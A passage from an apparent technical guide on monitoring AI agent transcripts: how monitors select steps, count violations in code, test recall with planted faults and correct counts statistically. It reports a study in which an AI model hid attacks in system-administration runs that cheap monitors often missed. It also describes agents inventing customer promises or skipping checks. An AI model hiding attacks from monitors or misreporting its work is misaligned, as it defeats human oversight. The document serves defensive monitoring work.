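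*Extract-then-score* monitoring also uses two models, but the first selects suspicious steps instead of writing a neutral record. Ben-Levi and colleagues tested this design with six inexpensive monitors on system-administration runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had hidden an attack. Security software had added hints about risky or unauthorised actions to the transcripts. The scoring model received the selected steps with their exact commands and results, and rated them from 0 to 100.

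The researchers varied which model did which job on a subset of 200 harmful and 200 harmless runs. The table shows recall at a 5% false positive rate, counting each whole run as one case.

| Model that selects steps | Model that scores them | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 51% |

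Improving the scorer helped more than improving the selector. It also costs less, because the scorer reads only a short extract. Averaging five scores from Qwen3.6-Flash raised recall from 51% to 60%.

Selection matters more for counting than these results suggest. One well-chosen step can be enough to give a run a high score, but a count is wrong if the selector omits any violation. A better scorer can't fix this, because it never receives the omitted step. Without the hints, the monitor had failed to notice the attack at all in 621 of 1,200 missed cases that the researchers sorted by cause.

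In both designs, the model that writes the ledger or selects the steps still reads the whole transcript, so it can miss details because the text is long. A monitor for very long transcripts needs both splitting, to address these misses, and a ledger, to help it judge scattered facts together.

### Calls and tokens

The cost depends mainly on how much text the software repeats. Take a transcript of 1,000 steps and 500,000 tokens. Suppose each call needs 3,000 tokens of instructions, and each part carries 5,000 tokens of overlap. The total input is then

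500,000 + number of calls × (3,000 + 5,000)

| Steps per part | Calls | Input tokens | Compared with a single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (single pass, no overlap) | 1 | 503,000 | 1 |
| 50 | 20 | 660,000 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 100 | 1.3 million | 2.6 times |
| 1 | 1,000 | 8.5 million | 17 times |

Splitting the transcript into parts of 50 steps therefore adds less than a third to the input. Rereading the transcript from the start after every 50 actions, as in the repeated checks described earlier, would take 5.25 million tokens. Judging each step in its own call uses far more tokens and may be worthwhile only when mistakes would have serious consequences, or for a few steps that an earlier stage has selected.

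The final judge adds little to the cost. A ledger of 30 findings at 60 tokens each is only 1,800 tokens long, so a company can afford to use its best model at this stage. Labeling all 1,000 steps at ten tokens each would add about 10,000 tokens of output across the 20 calls.

Checking five rules in separate calls would increase the 660,000 tokens to 3.3 million. One call can check all five, but the monitor then has to apply more definitions at once. Another option is *prompt caching*, which stores the processed text for reuse. In April 2026, Meridian Labs (2026) changed Inspect Scout to send its standard prompt in two blocks, one with the transcript and one with the text specific to each scanner. With Anthropic's models, later scanners of the same transcript can reuse the transcript block processed for the first scanner.

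## Leaving the counting to code

Once a monitor has recorded its findings step by step, ordinary software can count and sum them, compare the result with a limit and keep running totals, without arithmetic errors and with very little compute. The language model is needed only for questions that require judgment, such as whether an action broke a rule.

### From step labels to a verdict

Suppose a company lets a customer-service agent refund at most $1,000 a day. The agent can also pay customers through a credit tool, so someone has to judge which credits are really refunds. One day's log might contain these payments:

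| Step | Tool call | Label from the model | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | refund_order | Refund | $400 | Succeeded |
| 31 | issue_credit, "for the broken lamp" | Refund | $350 | Succeeded |
| 47 | refund_order | Refund | $300 | Failed |
| 58 | issue_credit, "birthday gift" | Not a refund | $50 | Succeeded |
| 90 | refund_order | Refund | $350 | Succeeded |

The model supplies only the labels. Software copies the amounts and outcomes from the log, so the model can't misquote them. A few lines of code then produce the verdict:

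```
total = 0
for each step of the day, in order:
    if label is "refund" and outcome is "succeeded":
        total = total + amount
        if total > 1000:
            report a breach at this step and stop
```

The total is $400 after step 12, $750 after step 31 and $1,100 after step 90, when the software reports the breach. If the company later raises the limit or decides to count failed attempts, it can change one line of code without running the model again.

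When the model marks a label as uncertain, the software can also calculate the total with and without that step. If step 58 were uncertain, the total would be $1,100 or $1,150, which is a breach either way. If step 31 were uncertain, the total would be $750 or $1,100, so a person should look at that step.

Some systems need no model, because fixed software can read everything from the log. Others combine a model's labels with fixed software, as in this example. In a third design, the model writes and runs its own code over the transcript.

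### Fixed checks on structured logs

If every refund went through one tool, software could add up the successful calls without labels. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested several such checks on agents built mostly on small open models.

The simplest check takes five lines of code. It tests whether an agent's last step is empty or only a tool call, which means the agent stopped without giving an answer. In 30 runs, it caught all seven of these silent aborts and raised no false alarms. With only seven cases, the result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 59%. But the check uses almost no resources, and a company could also apply it to the monitor's own replies.

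Two other checks test an agent's totals. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received, and the other confirms that the agent made every call the task required. Dubey wrote them after examining failures in one set of runs, then tested them unchanged on 120 new runs. The recalculation alone caught 54% of the failures, and the two checks together caught 93%, including all 36 arithmetic errors. They raised no false alarms on 64 correct runs.

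Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge on another labelled set, did worse, detecting 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagging 5.2% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted data. The two sets contain different failures, so the percentages don't show which method is better overall. Using both seems sensible, since recalculating a total won't reveal that an agent has abandoned its task. The checks also can't detect a wrong but plausible number in a tool result, because the agent's total will agree with it.

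Data pipelines use similar rules. A pipeline passes a table through a series of steps, and a faulty filter can drop 95% of the rows without an error message. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system that compares row counts before and after each step. The system issues a warning if the count falls by at least 30% or grows by at least 500%, and a critical alert if it falls by at least 90%. Monitoring takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds of a task that lasts 16 to 37 seconds on average, most of which is spent waiting for language models.

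A large drop in row count can be legitimate, as when a step summarises daily sales by month. Each step in Khurana's system therefore has a written contract that can state whether the output should have the same number of rows as the input, fewer or more. For a monitor that must label every transcript step, the contract would require 400 labels for 400 steps. A 30% threshold would be far too loose, because losing 20 labels could hide every violation in a transcript.

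### A model labels and fixed software adds

Fixed checks work only when the log contains the deciding fact in a form software can read. Otherwise, a model has to supply the label. The earlier study of rules about the order of events divided the work this way, and its small labelling models matched or beat much stronger models that judged whole logs.

Ehrlich and Blackman built the loop over items into their coding agent, Volt. The main model writes one instruction, such as "classify this question", and specifies the form of the answer. Software then sends each item to a model in a separate call, with up to 16 calls running at once. If an answer has the wrong form, the software sends the model a description of the error and retries. After a set number of failures, it marks the item as failed. The software writes the answers to a file, so they don't fill the main model's context window.

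In Volt, fixed software makes sure that the loop covers every item, and the main model writes a short script to add up the labels. Ehrlich and Blackman did not build a tool in which a model combines the answers because, in their experience, ordinary code does that better.

The comparison between Volt and Claude Code is useful because Claude Code has to invent its own way of splitting a long file each time. Both agents used Opus 4.6 as the main model and could use the smaller Haiku 4.5 for tasks such as labelling. On Oolong, the benchmark of aggregation questions, Claude Code was slightly ahead at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Volt led at every length from 32,000 tokens up, by 10.0 points at 256,000, 12.6 at 512,000 and 4.3 at a million.

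This is some evidence that a fixed loop becomes more valuable as texts get longer. However, Volt's average lead shrinks from 4.5 points to 2.3 if the questions the model recognised are put back in.

### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, give the model much more freedom. The model never receives the whole text. Instead, it works as follows:

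1. Software stores the text as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model how long the text is, how it begins and how to access the rest.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, for example to print the first ten lines.
3. The software runs the code and returns only a limited amount of what it prints. Longer results stay in variables.
4. The model writes a loop that cuts the text into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh model call with an instruction, such as to label every question in it. The loop stores the replies.
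5. The model writes code to combine the replies, looks at the result, and either continues working or submits an answer.

The *recursion depth* is the number of levels of calls below the main model. At depth 0, the model can run code but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can make ordinary model calls. At greater depths, the models it calls can also run code and make calls of their own.

Zhang and colleagues tested two models on 50 Oolong questions, each about a 131,000-token text. The smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls in the GPT-5 runs.

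| How the model worked | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole text directly | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Wrote code, with no model calls (depth 0) | 36.0 | 43.5 |
| Wrote code with model calls, depth 1 | 56.0 | 48.0 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 26.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 32.0 |

With 50 questions, each score could be off by about 14 points either way, so the differences among GPT-5's last three scores could easily be due to chance. The 20-point gap between GPT-5 with code alone and with model calls is stronger evidence of a real difference. Without calls, models had to use keyword rules, though Qwen3-Coder still scored higher this way than when it read the text directly. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and it did worse at depths 2 and 3 because the called models also wrote code, which led to more of these errors.

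This method doesn't guarantee that code does the adding. In one example in the system's instructions, a model rather than a program combines the answers from all the parts. A company that adapts these instructions for a monitor should change that example, especially since Zhang and colleagues found that examples strongly affect how the model divides its work.

Two published runs by Qwen3-Coder show other ways this can go wrong. In one, the model had to determine whether one category was more common than another among 3,182 quiz questions, and was told not to estimate. It wrote a loop that stopped after about 1,000 questions. Its answer was still right, because a sample of that size is often enough for a comparison, but a count made this way would have been about two thirds too low. The loop also added 30 to its tally of processed questions after each batch without checking that the batch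 had produced 30 labels.

In the other run, the model had to list pairs of users who met certain conditions. Its code had produced a list by the end of the first stage, but the model repeated the work five times and then wrote out an answer itself, which was wrong, instead of submitting the list its code had built.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated the method with two other models on 20 shorter Oolong texts of up to about 65,000 tokens. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when it read the texts directly, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0%, 42.1% and 33.7% in the same three conditions. It had found the answers when it scored 0%, but it wrote long explanations instead of the short replies that the scoring software required.

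So the method can hurt a model that already handles the text well. Each of Wang's scores comes from a single run of 20 questions, but a drop of more than 26 points is hard to explain by chance alone. The method can also be slow. Kimi K2 once worked for 20 minutes and then returned the code to print its answer instead of the answer itself.

Mitra and Ulukus (2026), in *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning*, add a review stage. For a counting question, the first call is meant to write a list of candidate events to a file. A fresh call then checks the list against the text and corrects it, and another recounts the corrected list. Later calls see the file and some short notes but not the earlier reasoning, so they are less likely to repeat its mistakes.

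On Oolong's real conversations, this raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 14% to 38% and its average cost from $0.14 to $0.44 per question. Mitra and Ulukus don't compare it with repeated ordinary attempts at the same total cost, so the gain may come partly from the extra computation. An accuracy of 38% is also too low for a monitor whose totals people will act on.

### Recursive Agent Harnesses

In Zhang and colleagues' basic version, the called models can only read their piece of text and reply. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* describes a system in which each called model is an agent that can search files, run commands and start further agents. A *harness* is the software that gives a model such tools.

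The main agent inspects the document and decides how to divide it. If there are five or fewer entries, it can start the other agents directly. If there are more, it writes a script that starts them all in parallel and gives each agent one entry or a group of entries. Every agent writes its findings to a shared file in a fixed format, and the script combines them. The main agent sees only the combined output.

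The test used 199 synthetic Oolong questions on documents of 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

| System | Model | Oolong score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading of the full text | GPT-5 | 59.2% |
| Recursive language model | GPT-5 | 64.4% |
| Codex, a coding agent | GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| Recursive agent harness | GPT-5 | 81.4% |
| Recursive agent harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% |

The first three scores come from an earlier paper by Cao and colleagues, and only the overall scores were available for comparison. The 22-point gap between direct reading and the harness also overstates what a monitor would gain on a transcript that fits in its context window. Four of the 13 document lengths, from 524,000 tokens up, exceed GPT-5's 272,000-token limit, so direct reading could not cover those documents in full.

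The harness reduced the effect of length but did not remove it. GPT-5 scored 87% or more at every length up to 64,000 tokens and between 53% and 80% at longer lengths. Sonnet 4.5 scored 77% or more at every length. Each figure is based on only 14 to 16 questions.

Questions with numerical answers are the most relevant to monitoring. GPT-5 with the harness scored 69.3% on these 59 questions, compared with 86% to 89% on questions about categories, users and comparisons. The paper partly attributes the lower score to Oolong's scoring rule for numbers. But the rule gives full credit to exact counts, so a score of 69.3% means at most 40 of the 59 counts were exactly right. Since code doesn't make mistakes in addition, most of the wrong counts probably came from wrong labels, missing entries or faults in the script.

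Some errors may also come from runs that never used the system properly. The paper reports in its main results that every run produced a script to start other agents, but its section on failures describes a few runs, mostly on longer documents, in which the main agent answered the question itself. A monitor's software should check that the script and its output file exist.

### Grades built from separate criteria

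A company can divide a judge's work in the same way, by having the judge score each criterion separately and software combine the scores with a stated formula, rather than asking the judge for one overall grade. AgentScope's *agent graders* provide components for this approach, with separate graders for questions such as whether an agent's plan is feasible. Most of them use a language model, but the one that measures how much new information an agent's observations add is ordinary code. The toolkit also includes a grader that assesses the whole run.

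The formula used to combine a judge's scores can change the result. Suppose a judge scores a coffee-ordering agent from 0 to 1 on the right items, the right price, a friendly tone and attention to allergies. If the agent ignores a dairy allergy but does everything else well, its scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, which looks decent. The product is 0, which is more sensible when a single failure can make a customer ill. But products fall quickly as criteria are added, and ten scores of 0.9 multiply to only about 0.35.

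Khurana's system decides whether generated code is reliable enough to skip a full test. The software runs the code on larger and larger samples of the data, then multiplies four scores, for stable columns, stable row counts, reasonable running time and the number of sample sizes passed. It skips the full test only if the product is above 0.92. Code that has passed only two sample sizes gets 0.60 on the last score, so it can't qualify however good its other scores are. Code that has passed three gets 0.95, so its other three scores must multiply to at least about 0.97. A reader can work out these requirements from the formula, but couldn't tell from an overall grade of "reliable" what would have changed it.

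A formula can also set how repetition affects severity. A company might take the severity of the worst violation and add one point for every ten repeats. Thirty rude replies, each with a severity of 2 out of 7, would together get a 5. Someone who thinks that is too harsh can change the formula and recalculate every past grade from the stored labels.

Being easy to check doesn't make the grade more accurate. Each added criterion gives the judge another chance to make an error. If a run must pass ten criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, independently, it will fail about 40% of faultless runs. An overall grade may avoid some of these errors, because the judge can discount a minor doubt. The formula also can't include a problem that has no criterion, which was the main weakness of the ordering agent's judge. An "other problem" criterion helps by sending such runs to a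 person instead of entering the calculation.

A company can find out which method is more accurate for a particular judge by grading the same runs both ways and comparing the results with human grades. The answer may differ between a pass/fail gate, where one misgraded criterion can change the result, and an average over many runs, where small errors matter less.

### Whether tools make miscounting obsolete

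A model with a code tool can count anything that software can count, which largely solves the problem of miscounting when the items are already labelled. A script that reads a "failed" field in a log will count failures exactly, however many there are.

Most violations have no such field. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) turns Oolong into a task of this kind by putting the text in a file and letting the model search, sort and count lines with standard commands. These commands can count every line that contains the word "refund", but they can't tell which lines describe a refund in other words. In the table at the start of this section, a search for "refund" finds only $750 in successful payments and misses the breach, because the agent recorded the $350 for the broken lamp as a credit.

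A model that can't fit the whole text in its context window may have little choice but to rely on text patterns or on printing selected parts, as *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) notes of a single agent faced with Oolong's long conversations. Keyword searches are still useful for finding extra candidates, as long as a model also reads the steps that the search didn't match.

Even when a model reads everything, labeling errors can make the total wrong. The earlier monitor reported an average of 18.6 violations instead of 12, even though code did the adding.

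Many monitors also have no tools. A monitor that reads a transcript in one call and must begin its reply with "true" or "false" can't run a script. Giving it tools makes each check slower and more expensive. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a GPT-5 question cost $0.14 on average with direct reading and $0.43 at depth 1, and the cost varied widely between runs. At $0.43 per transcript, a search like Anthropic's, through 481 million transcripts, would cost more than $200 million. The model can instead label the steps in a cheap call, and fixed software can count the labels. This avoids most of the expense, and the model needs no tools.

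A model that has a tool may still not use it well. Dubey's agents had a calculator, yet arithmetic errors were their most common failure. When Dubey returned failed runs to an earlier step and told the agents to use the calculator, 28% recovered, compared with 16% when the agents simply tried again, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling them which check had failed, without giving the right number, worked better, and 45% recovered.

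Code that the model writes for one transcript also needs checks that fixed software doesn't. The number of labelled items should equal the number in the transcript, a check that would have exposed the loop that stopped at about 1,000 questions. The software should take the total directly from the code's output, so that the model can't replace it with another number in its reply. It should also test the script on a short artificial log with a known total before using it on the transcript, and save the script with the verdict.

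These precautions are worth taking in an investigation, where each question may be new. For a rule that a company checks every day, an engineer can review one script, fix its faults and run the same version from then on.

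## Testing a monitor's counts and correcting them

When code adds up a monitor's labels, most of the errors left in the total come from the labels themselves. A company can measure these errors by planting known violations in clean transcripts and comparing the monitor's count with the true count. It can then use the measured error rates to correct counts from real transcripts.

### Planting known violations

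The test starts with violation-free transcripts of the company's own agents. The tester replaces some harmless steps with violations, records their step numbers, and saves the original transcript, called the *clean parent*, for comparison.

The edited transcript has to remain believable. If a planted command deletes a table, for example, the agent can't read from that table later. To avoid such contradictions, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) reran the edited list of tool calls in a fresh copy of a simulated environment, so that every tool result is real. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) planted errors in the runs of agents that work with patients' health records. When the agent's final answer mentioned an altered dose, Ghafouri changed the answer to match. Ghafouri also made 60 transcripts with harmless edits, such as reordered fields in a request, to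 check that the judges weren't reacting to the editing.

Someone should read every flag on a supposedly clean transcript before counting it as a false positive, because the flag may be correct. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges flagged some answers that had avoided the error the researchers were testing for. Human reviewers checked 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them: 22 flags pointed to other real errors, two came from mistakes in the researchers' labels, and one was unclear.

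### A small test grid

To separate the effects of length, number, position and kind, the tester changes one of them at a time. Each row below uses 30 transcripts. The last column gives the 95% interval if the monitor has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

| Test | Steps | Violations in each | Placement and kind | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 400 | 0 | None | False positive rate 1.8–2.3% |
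| Clean, long | 1,600 | 0 | None | False positive rate 1.9–2.1% |
| Baseline | 400 | 12 | Spread out, plain | Recall 86–93% |
| Longer | 1,600 | 12 | Spread out, plain | Recall 86–93% |
| Fewer | 400 | 3 | Spread out, plain | Recall 82–95% |
| More | 400 | 48 | Spread out, plain | Recall 88–91% |
| Middle only | 400 | 12 | Middle fifth, plain | Recall 86–93% |
| Disguised | 400 | 12 | Spread out, disguised | Recall 86–93% |

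At 500 tokens per step, one pass over all 240 transcripts uses about 84 million input tokens. A company whose agents run for several thousand steps should add rows for transcripts of that length, because monitors differ widely in how they handle long transcripts.

For each row, the tester should report recall, the false positive rate, the share of wrong verdicts and the *signed count error*, which is the monitor's count minus the true count. The monitor in the earlier 400-step example would have an average signed error of +6.6 on the baseline row, with a 95% interval of about 5.5 to 7.7. The tester should also report the average absolute error, because signed errors of +5 and −5 average to zero.

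Thirty transcripts provide much less evidence about verdicts, since each transcript yields only one. If the monitor gets all 30 right, its true error rate on verdicts could still be as high as 12%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 72 transcripts without a mistake, and showing that it is below 1% takes 367. Most of the extra transcripts should be close to the limit, where a small counting error changes the verdict. For the earlier $1,000 refund limit, the tester could use days with 33 refunds of $30 and days with 34.

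The intervals in the table assume independent errors, so they are probably too narrow. A *cluster bootstrap* accounts for errors that repeat within a transcript. The tester draws 30 transcripts at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed, and recalculates recall. The tester does this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Ghafouri resampled whole tasks, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled whole scientific papers rather than the individual review comments on them.

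### Paired discrimination

High recall on planted violations can be worthless if the monitor would have flagged the same transcripts anyway. Mohammadi's measure, *paired discrimination*, corrects for this:

paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the clean runs they came from

The test used a simulated customer-support desk where an agent handles refund requests. Mohammadi copied correct runs and planted one fault in each copy, with 50 copies for each of six kinds of fault. Four kinds, such as issuing a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible, left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged.

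One judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was the same as for the matching clean run, and it couldn't have detected them. Its recall on these four kinds still ranged from 34% to 76%. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, and its paired discrimination was zero.

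Recall differed because of where Mohammadi had planted the faults. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in an ordinary full-price refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent passed the case to a person because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Faults that could occur only in refund cases therefore seemed easy to catch.

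Mohammadi then showed the same model every step and told it to check each one against the procedure. It flagged all 200 faults of these four kinds and none of the 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of +1.00. With only 100 clean runs tested, its false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, about 40% of its flags would be false.

This second judge had both more information and different instructions, so Mohammadi also tested the other two combinations.

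| What the judge saw | What it was told to do | Clean runs flagged | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

Telling the judge to check each step made no measurable difference when it couldn't see the steps. When it could see them, the instruction raised discrimination from +0.69 to +1.00, and all of the gain came from faults that look routine. For example, some agents looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The judge flagged 6 of 50 such runs when told to judge the reply and all 50 when told to check each step. It caught every refund of the wrong amount under both instructions.

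The step-checking judge often missed invented promises at the end of the agent's reply. It caught a promise of a €10 voucher in all 8 runs, but it caught the other three invented promises only once in 42 runs. A monitor's instructions should therefore include a separate check of whether the transcript supports the agent's closing statement.

A smaller Llama model with the same step-checking instructions had a recall of 99%, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its verdicts were no use for telling faulty runs from clean ones. It still often named the right step in the faulty runs.

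Ghafouri found the same pattern with six open models and 416 planted clinical errors. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of correct runs and couldn't distinguish them from runs with errors that left the answer unchanged. When judges saw the full record, discrimination averaged 0.75. Wrongly reported clinical values were the hardest errors to detect, with discrimination of 0.45. In nine of the 40 explanations Ghafouri read for "safe" verdicts, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. The judge had found these errors but mislabelled them, so a clearer definition of a violation might help.

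For a monitor that reports a count, the equivalent score is its count on the planted transcript minus its count on the clean parent, divided by the number of violations planted. If each violation replaces a harmless step, this score is on average r − f, the recall minus the false positive rate. The example monitor reports about 18.56 on the planted transcript and 8 on the clean one, so its score is (18.56 − 8) ÷ 12 = 0.88. A broken monitor that always reports 12 would look perfect on the baseline row of the grid, but its paired score would be zero.

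Planted faults can also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi had a model run the support desk for 60 cases, and a rule checker found 13 in which the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13, but 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written as if the case were resolved, which never happened in the planted versions. Recall on planted violations is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate until people have checked some real transcripts.

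### Correcting a count

Once a company knows r and f, it can work backwards from the number of flags, C, to the number of violations, V. The earlier formula for the expected number of flags gives

C = rV + f(N − V) = fN + (r − f)V

and therefore

V = (C − fN) ÷ (r − f)

The numerator subtracts the flags that the monitor would raise on a clean transcript of the same length. Dividing by r − f makes up for the violations the monitor missed. With the example monitor's r = 0.90, f = 0.02, N = 400 and C = 18.6, the result is (18.6 − 8) ÷ 0.88, or about 12.

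This is the Rogan–Gladen formula used earlier to correct the HIV test results. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for shares instead of counts and traces it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. Suppose the company measured r = 0.90 on short transcripts, but recall on its 400-step transcripts is 0.60. The monitor then raises about 15 flags, and the formula returns (14.96 − 8) ÷ 0.88 = 7.9, which is further from the true count of 12 than the uncorrected 15. With the right recall, the formula would return (14.96 − 8) ÷ 0.58 = 12. A company should therefore measure both rates at each transcript length and use the rates for the length it is correcting.

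*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* relies on a similar assumption. The researchers measured a model's error rates on pairs of review comments that involved AI reviewers, then used those rates to correct its results on pairs written by two humans. They call the assumption plausible but untested.

Error rates can also change without any change in the transcripts. Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software, and its recall on the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. At MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, though the answers hadn't become less accurate. After any change to the judge model or its serving software, r and f need to be measured again.

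When violations are rare, an error in f does far more damage than an error in r:

| Rates used in the formula | Corrected count (true count 12) |
|---|---|
| r = 0.90, f = 0.02 (correct) | 12.0 |
| r = 0.85, f = 0.02 | 12.7 |
| r = 0.90, f = 0.01 | 16.4 |
| r = 0.90, f = 0.03 | 7.5 |

If the company estimated f from 1,000 harmless steps and found 20 false flags, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%, and the corrected count from 7 to 15. The 12,000 harmless steps in the first row of the grid would narrow the corrected count to between 11 and 13. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles that models recommended existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three labelled examples of titles that didn't exist, which was far too few, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

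The formula also becomes unstable when r and f are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If a monitor flags 30% of violations and 20% of harmless steps, each extra flag raises the corrected count by 10.

Even when the monitor's error rates are known exactly, the formula is poorly suited to single transcripts. The number of flags varies by chance, and for the example monitor the corrected count has a standard deviation of about 3.3. On a clean transcript, the corrected count would be negative nearly half the time. Chance variation matters much less over many transcripts. A hundred transcripts like the example would produce about 1,856 flags, and the corrected total would be 1,200, with a standard deviation of about 34.

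### Which steps people should check

To measure error rates on real transcripts, people have to label some of the steps. A simple random sample is inefficient when violations are rare. The hundred transcripts above contain 40,000 steps, including 1,200 violations. In a random sample of 600 steps, reviewers would find about 18 violations and could conclude only that the total is between about 760 and 1,880. If the monitor had flagged 16 of the 18, its recall could be anywhere from 65% to 99%.

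Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that MagicSchool included random samples of real use in its tests, but true failures were too rare in these samples to affect the results, and the team switched to synthetic cases.

*Stratified sampling* gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. The company sorts steps into groups, samples each group separately, multiplies the violation rate in each sample by the size of its group, and adds the results. Here the monitor flagged 1,856 steps, of which about 58% (1,080) are real violations, and left 38,144 unflagged, of which about 0.31% (120) are. If reviewers check 180 flagged steps and 420 unflagged ones, the estimated total has a standard deviation of about 125, compared with about 280 for a random sample of 600 steps.

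The weights are essential for estimating recall because each unflagged step in the sample represents 91 steps, while each flagged one represents only about 10. Reviewers would find about 105 real violations among the flagged steps in the sample and one or two among the unflagged. These counts give a recall of 99% without the weights and 90% with them.

The estimate is still least reliable for the unflagged group. About one time in four, reviewers would find no violations among the 420 unflagged steps they checked. The *rule of three* says that if none of n checked items is a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Here that is 0.7%, or some 270 missed violations. Splitting this group again helps, for example by separating steps that delete, send or pay for something. If 2,000 unflagged steps did one of these things and contained 108 of the 120 misses, reviewers would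 find about eleven by checking 200 of them. They would still need to check some of the other steps, because a monitor can miss kinds of violation that nobody expected.

The audit should include transcripts of every length, so the company can see whether recall falls in long ones. For cumulative rules, reviewers need the whole transcript or a list of the relevant steps. They should label steps without seeing the monitor's verdict. The labelling form in the recommender audit showed the judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases people towards agreeing with it.

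Lee and colleagues propose an adaptive way to divide the human labels between the two error rates, which shortens the interval around the corrected result. Another method, PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the Rogan–Gladen formula, doesn't need r and f. It starts from the share of violations that people found in a random sample and adjusts it for the difference between the monitor's flag rate in the sample and its flag rate across all steps. Suppose people find violations in 3.0% of the sampled steps, and the monitor flags 5.0% of the sample but only 4.6% of all steps. The sample probably contained slightly more violations than average, so in the simplest version the estimate falls by 0.4 percentage points to 2.6%. However, PPI++ needs a separate audit for each agent, whereas with the Rogan–Gladen formula a company can reuse r and f for another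 agent if the monitor's error rates are the same for both.

### Requiring every run to agree

MagicSchool's monitoring shows how repeated runs can reduce false alarms. Each of its judges checks the AI's answers to teachers and students for one kind of fault, such as a false claim or excessive praise. Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined those failures and did not confirm 94% of them.

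Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes to 21 of these judges. For most of them, the same model now judges each answer three to five times, and a flag reaches the main review queue only if every run fails the answer. They also chose a model for each judge separately and rewrote the instructions so that judges fail an answer only for a clear violation.

On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the original judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. The new judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct, a precision of 49%. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but the exact figures are less certain because the team tuned the judges on the same cases and checked the two sets of flags differently, using both fixed rules and human review for the first set but only human review for the second.

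A judge that never flags anything raises no false alarms, so the team also wrote 570 answers with severe, unmistakable faults. After the changes, every judge flagged all of the faulty answers written for it, which numbered from 12 to 79. For the judge with 12, the true detection rate could be as low as 73.5%. The set contained no borderline faults, so it doesn't show how many moderate ones the changed judges miss.

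Repetition probably contributed less than the new instructions did. When the team ran three of the judges three times instead of once and changed nothing else, flags fell by about 40%. These judges flagged at most 2% of cases, so if their errors had been independent, the chance of three in a row would have been below 1 in 100,000, and nearly all the false flags would have disappeared. Most of the flags must have come from cases that the judge flagged every time.

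The earlier studies of repeated judging found that voting can't correct a mistake that every run makes. A vote across three runs of Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those misses no run had flagged anything. The best of Ghafouri's six judges scored 0.81 on discrimination, and combining all six raised this to only about 0.85 because their errors largely overlapped.

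Requiring several runs to agree also lowers a count. If the example monitor's errors were independent and three runs all had to agree, its recall would fall to 0.9³, or 73%, and there would be almost no false flags. It would report about 8.7 violations instead of 12. That may be acceptable for a review queue, but a count would have to be corrected using the new recall. The instruction changes have a similar effect. MagicSchool now requires a fault to dominate the answer for six of the judges, which would exclude most of the single violations that a monitor has to count.

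Even an accurate count can be a poor measure of a fault, as MagicSchool's old rule for excessive praise shows. The rule failed any answer with three or more praising phrases close together, even when the praise was specific and came with corrections. The new rule fails an answer only if it has at least five praising phrases and the praise crowds out the teaching.

### Right once or right every time

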